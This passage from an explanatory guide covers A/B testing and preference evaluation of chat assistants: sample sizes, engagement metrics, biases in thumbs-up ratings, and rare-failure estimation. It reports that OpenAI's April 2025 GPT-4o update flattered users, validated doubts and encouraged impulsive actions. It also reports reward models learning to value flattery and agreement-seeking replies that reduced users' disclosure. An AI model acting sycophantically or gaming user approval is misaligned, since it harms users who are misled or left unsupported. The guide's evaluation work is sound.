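The following example shows why no method can beat c/2. Suppose 9% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other, while the remaining 91% get nothing from the special response and 0.04 from each of the others. At c = 5, the minority almost always chooses the special response over another, while the majority chooses the other response only slightly more than half the time. These preferences cancel out, so every pair splits almost exactly 50–50. No method can therefore identify the special response from the comparisons, even though it gives the average user about 2.5 times as much benefit as any other.

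The upper limits come from drawing one straight line above the Bradley-Terry curve and another below it. The average of a straight-line function of benefit depends only on the average benefit, so these lines turn a win rate into a limit on the gap in average benefit. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time. That policy at least ties with the one that gives the most benefit, so the proof needs the lines only once. RLHF compares each response with a pool of alternatives, so the proof needs the lines twice, once for the response RLHF picks and once for the best one, which squares the limit.

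In the proof that RLHF can do exponentially badly, nearly all comparisons match response A or response B against a third response, C, which the starting policy almost never writes. The policy can't move far enough to write C, so only the order of A and B matters, and the reward model infers that order from their records against C. A tiny group that loves B can give it the better record, although A is far better for the average user. Gölz and colleagues don't know how badly RLHF can do when people compare responses that the policy writes. Collecting comparisons from the team's own recent model, as the first section recommended, removes the mismatch in this proof but doesn't guarantee a good result.

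These are worst cases, so the team can't use them to estimate its own loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, ran a small test using people's real ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured benefit with held-out ratings. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method, which can serve different groups differently. That group therefore got roughly 78% and 93%, respectively, of the benefit that the best fixed mix of coffees for its members would have given.

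### Testing reward models on individual taste

A team that wants to tailor its assistant to each user needs a reward model that can predict what that user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of about five things that the user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer using this list and another that deliberately avoided everything on it. The reward model should prefer the first.

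Human raters scored the preferred answers at 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for covering the user's list, and the others at about 1.5. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two answers differ only in personal fit. But the raters also found the preferred answers 0.4 to 0.7 points more helpful in general, so a reward model could pick the preferred answer in some pairs without any information about the user's taste.

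Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers, was also the most accurate judge of them, scoring 72.4% to 75.9% depending on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. When given the user's list, Gemini scored at least 97.8% on every topic.

In the main test, the general reward models saw nothing about the user, so they could only apply general taste, which partly overlaps with personal taste. The 75.9% figure therefore doesn't measure how well reward models adapt to individuals. When the researchers added the user's earlier questions, the models' accuracy fell. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes. With this list, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level.

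Ma and colleagues also claim that scores on their test strongly predict the quality of the resulting assistant. They used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, and then to train a very small policy with PPO. Another language model judged the answers against the users' lists. The rank correlation between these judgments and accuracy on the test was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.14 or less for two older tests of personal taste.

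With only six reward models, about a quarter of random orderings would reach 0.37. The least accurate of the six produced the second-best results in both experiments. One measure that emphasises the top of the ranking is much higher, at 0.92 for selection and 0.93 for training, largely because one reward model came first on both the test and the downstream tasks. Two other measures of this kind give only 0.34 to 0.57. The claim may be true, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

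### Disagreement within five countries

Comparisons also can't detect a preference for a kind of response that wasn't offered. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. In most cases, the researchers had selected responses that expressed opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, or security and self-expression.

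People's choices varied widely within every country, but the values they reflected differed little between countries, so a team that reported results only by country would miss most of this disagreement. Twenty-one language models also answered the same prompts. In English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, and only 41% of participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

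The way responses are generated affects what annotators can choose from. When a model wrote four responses independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that favoured security. Asking the model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement on a single prompt.

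The researchers chose survey responses that would bring out differences in values, so people may disagree less about ordinary replies. The team's comparisons could still have the same gap. If its assistant now rarely writes blunt replies, the team can't learn who would choose them unless it adds some on purpose.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had to weigh a small group's strong preference when it retired GPT-4o, an older model that some users loved for its warmth. It had removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this was about 100,000 people (*Panicked about losing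 GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

The 0.1% probably understates the model's popularity among people who could use it. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, for example, the share among those with access would be 2%. The figure also doesn't measure how much the model's users cared about it. Some sent thousands of messages to a podcast during an appearance by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Others began building their own versions through OpenAI's API, where the model remained available.

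A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users were losing a support system and might grieve as they would for a friend. She also thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills.

But strong attachment to a model doesn't prove that it is good for the user. Critics had described one version of GPT-4o as almost sycophantic, and people may become attached to an assistant because it flatters them. Users also complained that guardrails in newer models discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o, so OpenAI had deliberately removed part of what they missed.

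The case for keeping GPT-4o available was stronger than the case for making it the default. If every other user would lose 1 unit from a GPT-4o default, each of the 0.1% would have to gain 999 units to offset the loss. Keeping the model as an option would have harmed other users much less, mainly by taking staff time that OpenAI wanted to spend on newer models. OpenAI instead offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm and a "Friendly" style. It would have to follow up with the remaining users to find out whether these replaced what they had lost, because their share of traffic doesn't measure that.

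### What to report

The team should choose its groups before it sees any results, based on how people use the assistant and whom the change might affect. Suppose it collects 2,000 comparisons at random, puts each user in one group, and gets these results for the warmer candidate:

| Group | Share of users | Comparisons | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and conversation | 50% | 1,000 | 60% | 57–63% |
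| Work and study | 40% | 800 | 49% | 46–52% |
| Quick facts | 8% | 160 | 47% | 39–55% |
| Screen-reader users | 2% | 40 | 35% | 20–50% |

The overall win rate is 54%, a modest success. Screen-reader users have to listen to every extra sentence, and they may dislike the candidate intensely or hardly at all. Estimating a group's win rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 comparisons. Random sampling would need more than 53,000 comparisons to get that many from a group that makes up 2% of users. Recruiting separately from each of the four groups takes far fewer, about 4,300 in all, and the groups can then be weighted by their real shares to get the overall figure. Brodkey and colleagues find a similar pattern in their theory, where the number of comparisons needed grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share but only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

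The report should also name the worst-off group, but the lowest of many noisy results will usually look worse than it is. If 20 groups all have a true win rate of 54% and each supplies 100 comparisons, the lowest measured win rate will be around 45% by chance. The team should therefore collect fresh comparisons from that group before acting. It should report how strongly each group feels, because the group with the lowest win rate may not be the one that loses most. Even a detailed breakdown can miss harm to very few users, so detecting that harm requires separate tests.

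An average can also hide a split within a group, because users who waver and users who form two firmly opposed camps can produce the same win rate. To tell these cases apart, the team can have some users judge ten or more pairs each and report the spread of their individual win rates.

A reward model can also estimate the spread of opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. The training data mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness without marking which was which. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of these prompts. A model that ranked responses by the low end of their range did so on 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

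If groups want different things, the team could give each its own version. In the 70/30 example, serving X to the people who prefer it and Y to everyone else beats serving Y to all by 0.7 units per user. But if the team guesses wrong for 24% of each group, the gain falls to about 0.17 units, because people who strongly prefer Y lose a lot when they get X. If the error rate in each group is above about 32%, personalising is worse than giving everyone Y.

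Letting users choose a style avoids guessing what they prefer, but people who never open the settings keep the default. Inferring their taste from past conversations means storing and using personal information. Testing also takes more work, since ten overlapping yes-or-no traits can produce 1,024 combinations. Brodkey and colleagues avoid training a separate policy for each combination by learning one policy for all the groups, but they have tried this only on small sets of options, and using it in a product still requires knowing which groups each user belongs to.

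With personalisation, the people least likely to report errors can also get the worst ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer increased errors most when users held mistaken beliefs and expressed emotion. Users who choose the warm version may be happier with it and still get more false answers, so the team should check accuracy separately for each version it offers.

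## Running an online A/B test

Annotators compare two replies side by side, but users see only one. To learn whether users act on the warmer candidate's replies and come back the next day, the team has to give that candidate to some users and compare them with users who keep the current version.

An online A/B test assigns users to versions at random instead of letting them opt in. People who chose a warmer candidate would mostly be people who like warmth, so a high return rate among them would prove little. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything but the version they get, including traits that nobody recorded. If their behaviour then differs by more than chance would explain, the candidate caused the difference.

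That conclusion holds for the behaviour the team measured, among users like those in the test, during the days it ran. It also applies to the candidate as a whole. Nie and colleagues recorded a 1.7% rise in one measure of engagement for version 9 of Meta's chat characters. They credit a rise of the same size to image generation, which they launched in that version. The test is good evidence that users responded to the new version as a whole, but it can't show whether the language model improved.

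### Designing the test

**Unit of randomisation.** The team should randomise users, not conversations. If it assigned each conversation separately, most regular users would get both versions, and the team couldn't attribute a return visit to either one. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) gives the general rule that the unit a team randomises can't be smaller than the unit it measures. A user who got a warm assistant in the morning and a blunt one in the afternoon would also react to the switch between them.

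According to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), experiments on products sold through business contracts typically randomise whole accounts rather than individual users, because colleagues on the same contract must have the same features.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a 2026 test of AI search on the social app RedNote. The developers assigned each user to a group using a number computed from the user's ID, so returning users stayed in the same group. All the groups ran over the same period, so a holiday or a news event would have affected them equally.

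Before looking at any outcome, the team should count the users in each group. If it planned equal groups and got 500,000 users in one and 505,000 in the other, the gap is about five standard errors, which is far too large to be chance. Perhaps the candidate replies more slowly and some users leave before the system logs them. The groups are then no longer comparable, and the team has to find the fault and run the test again.

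**Share of traffic.** For a given number of users, two equal groups give the most precise comparison. Putting half of all traffic on each version would maximize precision, but it would expose millions of people to an unproven assistant. Meta's 10% per arm is a compromise between speed, risk and statistical power. Baidu, the Chinese search company, tested its AI search system on 1% of its search traffic, according to *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025). Each test also takes several days and uses traffic that other tests need, as *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) points out. With 10% arms and no overlap, a company can run five separate comparisons at a time, or compare nine candidates with one shared control.

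**Duration.** People ask an assistant different things on a Tuesday morning and a Sunday night, so a test should last a whole number of weeks. One week is common, though it can't show effects that take longer to develop.

**Primary metric.** The team should name one metric in advance as the basis for its decision. If it tracks 20 independent metrics and the candidate has no effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly at the usual 5% threshold. In the running example, the primary metric is the share of satisfied conversations. A classifier labels each finished conversation by whether the user got what they came for.

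**Guardrail metrics** are measurements that must not worsen, such as the rate of false answers, complaints or response time. A team can easily mistake "no significant difference" for "no harm". Suppose the candidate's rate of false answers is 0.3 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +1.0. The difference isn't significant, but the candidate could still be adding a false answer to one conversation in 100. The team should decide before the test how much worsening it would tolerate, and pass the candidate only if the whole interval is below that limit.

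**Stopping rule.** If a team checks the results daily for seven days and stops at the first significant one, the probability of a false positive rises from 5% to about 17%. To keep it at 5%, the team can check only once, at the end, or use a stricter threshold of about 1.3% at each of the seven checks. The team should still stop immediately if a serious fault appears, because the rule is only meant to prevent it from declaring a false success.

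### How many conversations the test needs

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard rule for a 5% significance threshold and 80% statistical power. For a metric that is a share, it comes to

n per arm ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share and d is the change the team wants to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power.

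Suppose users are satisfied with 80.0% of conversations now, and the team would consider a rise to 80.5% worth having. To detect that rise, the test needs 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.005², or about 102,000 independent conversations per arm. The standard error of the difference between the arms is then about 0.18 points, so the measured difference is significant if it exceeds 0.35 points, or 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is 0.5 points, the measured one will exceed 0.35 about 80% of the time.

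Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of conversations needed, so detecting a quarter-point rise takes about 410,000 conversations and detecting a tenth of a point takes 2.6 million. At 10 million conversations a day, 1% of traffic supplies 100,000, so it seems the team could detect a half-point rise in little more than a day.

### When users have many conversations

The calculation underestimates how many conversations the team needs because conversations with the same user, like preference pairs from one long chat, aren't independent. If every user has m conversations, and ρ is the correlation between two conversations with the same user, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many conversations. With 8 conversations per user in a week and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.4.

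| Change to detect | Conversations per arm, if independent | Conversations per arm, 8 per user | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 61,000 | 7,700 |
| 0.5 points | 102,000 | 246,000 | 31,000 |
| 0.25 points | 410,000 | 983,000 | 123,000 |
| 0.1 points | 2.6 million | 6.1 million | 768,000 |

At 8 conversations per user per week, the team has 8.75 million weekly users. An arm with 1% of them has 87,500 users, which is enough to detect a change of half a point but not a quarter of a point. An arm with 10% is enough to detect a change of a tenth of a point. Changes within smaller groups of users are harder to detect. Screen-reader users make up 2% of the total, so a 10% arm contains 17,500 of them, and the team could reliably detect only changes of about 0.7 points or more.

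Adding new users to a test provides much more information than running it for longer with the same users. If the same users return for a second week and the correlation between each user's conversations stays the same, the team collects twice as many conversations but gains only about 20% more information.

Real users also differ in how often they talk to the assistant. Zhou and colleagues handle this with the delta method, a standard approximation for the variance of a ratio. For each user, let N be the number of conversations and S the number of satisfied ones, and let r be the overall share satisfied. The calculation can be written as

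h = variance of (S − rN) / (average N)²

users per arm ≈ 16h / d²

S − rN is how many more satisfied conversations a user had than someone with average satisfaction would have had in the same number of conversations. If some heavy users are very satisfied and others very dissatisfied, S − rN varies widely across users and the test needs more people.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five invented users, who had 1, 3, 5, 2 and 10 sessions, of which 1, 3, 1, 0 and 8 succeeded. For these users, h is 0.151, so detecting a five-point rise takes 949 users per arm, or about 3,986 sessions. The rule for independent data gives only 1,440 sessions. In practice, they found that an experiment that the usual formula sized at one week on 10% of traffic needed four weeks.

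The team also has to choose whether to weight every conversation or every user equally. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) notes that the two averages can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 90 light users have one conversation each and 10 heavy users have 40 each, and everyone starts at 80% satisfied. The candidate raises satisfaction to 84% among light users and lowers it to 78% among heavy users. Averaged over users, satisfaction rises to 83.4%, but averaged over conversations, it falls to 79.1%. Both averages are valid, so the team should pick one before it sees the data.

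A candidate may also change how many conversations people have. Suppose a user has 10 conversations a week and is satisfied with 8 of them. With a warmer assistant, the user is still satisfied with 8 of those 10, but also has 2 friendly chats and enjoys both. The satisfied share rises from 80% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing sessions per user as a separate metric whenever a change might affect it, and a warmer personality very likely would.

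### Engagement breadth and depth at Meta

Nie and colleagues ran some of the best-documented A/B tests of a conversational product, on Meta's chat characters. They tested every new model and any promising change to the training recipe for seven days. For example, training on prompts from the latest model's traffic instead of earlier models' traffic raised one of their two main metrics by 1.6% and the other by 10.6%.

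Those metrics are engagement breadth and engagement depth:

breadth = average over all users of (periods in which the user engaged / periods in the window)

depth = total engagement of all users / number of users who engaged at all

If the periods are days, someone active on three days out of seven contributes 3/7 to breadth. For depth, engagement can be measured by a count, such as messages sent. For both metrics, the lift is 100 × (value in the test arm / value in the control arm − 1). The researchers calculated the variance from each user's total, which accounts for the correlation between the same user's activity on different days.

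The table shows the lifts for the eight versions they released after the public launch, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Breadth lift, % | Depth lift, % |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
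| 13 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

Six of the eight versions improved both metrics, and in four of those six, both intervals exclude zero. Nie and colleagues say that seven versions improved both. Each metric rose in seven versions, but not in the same seven.

Live tests can reveal problems that a reward model misses. A reward model trained on user traffic scored Version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest rate for any version, yet users who got Version 12 engaged less deeply. The researchers attributed this to reward over-optimisation.

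The depth figures need more caution than the breadth figures because depth excludes users who didn't engage. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the version a user gets may affect whether they engage, so the engaged users in the two groups may differ.

Suppose the control arm has 50 active users, of whom 40 send 12 messages each and 10 send 2 each. Depth is 500/50, or 10 messages per active user. If the candidate drives away the 10 light users and changes nothing for the rest, depth rises to 480/40, or 12, so the test shows a 20% lift even though the candidate lost a fifth of its active users. Conversely, if a candidate attracted 10 new light users and kept everyone else, depth would fall to 520/60, or 8.7, although nobody had sent fewer messages.

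Breadth covers everyone in the analysis, so reading it alongside depth gives some protection against mistaking lost users for a gain in depth. Both measures rose for versions 11, 13 and 14, so lost users are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Total engagement divided by all users in the group, with zeros for those who did nothing, is a safer measure. It would fall by 4% in the first case and rise by 4% in the second.

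### Biases in thumbs-up data

Many assistants let users mark a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The data is cheap and comes from real users, and in a small study at Meta, a model that predicted thumbs-up ratings largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still decided not to train the policy directly against these predictions, because the ratings had several biases:

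- Users tended to rate a reply at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained on the ratings learned to value flattery.
- They rarely rewarded a clarifying question, but did reward the concrete answer that followed it. The model therefore preferred long answers to questions, even though the question may have made the answer possible.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied with the type of use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict ratings by recognising the type of use, without judging the reply.
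- The model paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, and too little to the reply it was supposed to judge.

Meta instead used the predictions as an extra score for ranking candidate replies when it assembled training data, where they could do less damage.

The same biases affect an A/B test that uses thumbs ratings as a metric. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive in friendly conversation and 60% in work tasks, whichever version users get. If the warmer candidate leads people to chat more, so that friendly conversation grows from 50% to 60% of rated conversations, the positive share rises from 75% to 78% even though the assistant is no better at either use. The team can check for this by comparing the versions within each type of use, although the people who engage in each type may differ between versions.

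Ratings are also scarce. If users rate one conversation in 100, the team needs about 10 million conversations per arm to collect 102,000 ratings, which takes ten days with 10% of traffic in each arm. Thumbs ratings also have the same weakness as depth, because users choose whether to rate. If a candidate prompts more people to rate by amusing them, its average covers a different mix of users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

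OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after an A/B test with positive results. The company published two explanations within days, and the New York Times reported further details in November.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

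Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process didn't include a sycophancy evaluation. It relied on the measurements over the testers' impressions.

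OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later added sycophancy tests and changed its rules for release.

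OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It therefore judged the update partly by the same kind of rating it had rewarded in training. If flattery earned thumbs up during training, it would have earned them in the test too, so the test wasn't an independent check for flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

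The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account is somewhat different and says the problem was not explicitly flagged during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the newspaper's account suggests that some staff understood the problem better than OpenAI's implies.

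After the complaints, OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. An A/B test only compares a candidate with the current version. If the current version already flatters people, a candidate that flatters them equally will show no difference on a sycophancy metric, so the team also needs to measure sycophancy against a fixed standard.

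Neither account gives the size of the test or of its effects. The public backlash doesn't prove that the test was wrong about what most users preferred, because the people who complained online weren't a random sample. Most users may have liked HH and returned more often.

### Too little data, the wrong metric and harmful preferences

An A/B test can mislead a team for three different reasons, and collecting more data corrects only one of them.

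**Too little data.** Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, discuss a published test of two web pages. Three of 82 visitors to the old page did what the company wanted, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one. The publisher announced a 337% improvement and a p-value of 0.009. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no effect. It isn't the probability that the change had no effect, which depends on how often such changes work:

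P(no effect | significant improvement) = 0.025π / (0.025π + power × (1 − π))

Here π is the share of tested changes that have no effect, and 0.025 is the chance that such a change produces a significant improvement. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that the web page test had a power of only about 3% for a realistic effect. At that power, a significant result has a 63% chance of being false even if a third of tested changes work. At 80% power, the chance would be about 6%. If only one change in ten works, the chance is 22% even at 80% power, so a team that tries many weak ideas should require stronger evidence or repeat its successful tests.

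Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find. With 10,000 independent conversations per arm, a measured rise in satisfaction has to reach about 1.1 points to be significant. If the true rise is 0.5 points, the team will usually miss it, and any significant improvement they do measure will be at least twice the true one. Including more users in the test reduces both problems.

**The wrong metric.** Adding users doesn't help if the metric measures something other than what the team cares about. For example, Baidu's researchers counted a 0.52% rise in the time people spent with its AI search system as an improvement, while OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Either can be right, because a user may stay to read a useful answer or to repair a useless one. The team's own classifier has a similar weakness if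 it treats thanks as a sign of satisfaction, since people may thank a warm assistant more readily whether or not it helped. A million independent conversations per arm would measure the difference in the rate of thanks to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but wouldn't show whether users got what they needed.

The team can address this by comparing the metric with a more direct measure of the goal. For example, the next day it could ask a random sample of users in both arms whether the advice worked, and drop the classifier if its labels don't match the users' answers.

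An A/B test may accurately show that users prefer the candidate and return to it, even though it harms them by flattering them or confirming a false belief. A better measure of satisfaction would not detect this harm, because it would only confirm that users prefer the candidate.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how users of a mental-health chatbot would behave after each reply, then used it to choose replies in simulated conversations. Choosing replies by a weighted mix of 26 signals raised the predicted chance that users would return. Choosing replies only to make users agree achieved 95% of that gain. But replies chosen for agreement and similar signals also led the simulated users to write shorter messages. Signs of distress became rarer, which Zhu and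 colleagues interpret as people disclosing less, not feeling better. A developer who tracked only return visits and distress would have seen both improve and could have missed the drop in disclosure.

These were simulated users, and a second model predicted whether they would return, so the 95% may not hold for real people. The experiment still shows why a team can't use return visits to rule out sycophancy and needs a measure that doesn't depend on what users like. The team can draw random conversations from both arms and have independent graders check the assistant's claims without knowing which version wrote the replies. Detecting a rise in false answers from 4% to 5% of conversations takes about 6,900 graded conversations per arm. Because users are randomly assigned to the arms, a significant rise would mean that the warmer candidate had caused the extra false answers, even if the users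 who received them were pleased.

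## Estimating the rate of rare, serious failures

Graders can detect a rise in false answers from 4% to 5% of conversations because false answers are fairly common. The failures that worry a team most are much rarer, such as encouraging a user in a manic episode to stop taking their medication or giving instructions to someone planning suicide. Suppose failures this serious occur in 1 in 10,000 conversations with the current version and 2 in 10,000 with the warmer candidate. At 10 million conversations a day, the candidate would produce 1,000 more serious failures daily.

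Average satisfaction would hardly change. Even if every extra failure turned a satisfied user into a dissatisfied one, the satisfied share would fall by 0.01 percentage points, a fiftieth of the half-point gain the team hopes for. The average could also rise, because a reply that confirms a user's delusion may delight them.

### Counting failures directly

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, at 80% power, the team needs

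n per arm ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If graders never make a mistake, the A/B sample-size rule with a separate variance for each arm gives about 235,000 conversations per arm to detect a rise from 1 to 2 failures in 10,000. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in a million takes about 23.5 million per arm. However rare the failures are, detecting a doubling takes enough conversations to produce about 24 failures from the current version and 47 from the candidate.

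There is enough traffic at the higher rate, since an arm with 10% of conversations collects 235,000 in under six hours. But reading both arms at three minutes per conversation would take 23,500 hours. An A/B test also exposes users to the failures it counts, so the team should learn as much as it can about the worst ones before running it.

A test that finds no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the test rules out rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or 300 failures a day for this team. After 5,000, it could be 6 in 10,000, three times the rate assumed for the candidate.

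### Errors in the classifier

Since people can't read 470,000 conversations, the team will probably have a classifier flag the suspicious ones. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it doesn't flag. Suppose these are 90% and 99.9%.

In a day with 1,000 failures, the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, which is about 10,000, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If failures double, the total number of flags rises from about 10,900 to 11,800. That small rise is much harder to detect than a doubling:

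| Current rate | Failures a day | Conversations per arm to detect a doubling, perfect labels | Same, using the classifier's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 23,500 | 45,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 235,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2.35 million | 196 million |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 23.5 million | 19 billion |

The last column also assumes that false flags are equally common in both arms, but the candidate's different writing style may affect the classifier. If sympathetic language raises the share of harmless conversations the classifier flags from 0.10% to 0.11%, the extra flags will slightly outnumber those from a real doubling of failures, and more traffic won't help the team tell the two apart.

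If reviewers read the flagged conversations and judge them correctly, the false flags drop out and the test needs only about 261,000 conversations per arm. Those conversations contain about 590 flags in total, which one person could read in less than a week.

Reviewers can't check for missed failures as easily. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a failure, a classifier with 90% sensitivity misses about one failure per 100,000 conversations, so reviewers would have to read about a million unflagged conversations to find ten. The team will probably have to measure sensitivity on examples it has written or collected, which may be easier to recognise than failures in live traffic.

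### How many users are in distress

OpenAI faced these problems when it estimated how many people show signs of a mental-health emergency while using ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the percentages in the table below. The last column comes from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, which applied those percentages to 800 million weekly users.

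| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures count users who may be in difficulty, regardless of whether ChatGPT contributed to the difficulty or replied well.

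OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement matter a great deal at these rates. For example, the classifier described above would falsely flag 0.1% of messages, ten times the figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI's system must produce far fewer false flags than that, or OpenAI must have corrected the result for them. Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad reply. Clinicians who rated responses to such conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

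If the same shares held for the team's 8.75 million weekly users, about 6,100 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. An A/B arm with 1% of users would include about 61 of these people. Suppose 10% of them get a dangerous reply from the current version and 20% from the candidate. That would be about 6 people in one arm and 12 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10% of users in each arm, the counts would be about 61 and 122, a clear difference if the team looks at this group separately.

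Filtering for crisis conversations can greatly reduce the number a team has to grade. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves someone in crisis and the assistant fails in 10% of those, so the overall failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, the team has to grade about 200 crisis conversations per arm, instead of 235,000 conversations of all kinds. It still has to find those 200 among about 200,000 conversations, and it will miss failures in any crisis conversation that its filter doesn't recognise.

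### Hard prompts

The team can find failures without searching live traffic by writing or collecting prompts that are likely to cause them. OpenAI tested its October 2025 update on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The new version of GPT-5 met the company's guidelines in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. The share of inadequate replies therefore fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimated a smaller reduction, 65%, for difficult mental-health conversations in live traffic.

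The two figures differ because OpenAI chose test conversations that its models were likely to fail. These conversations are useful for finding weaknesses and checking fixes, but as OpenAI notes, the error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

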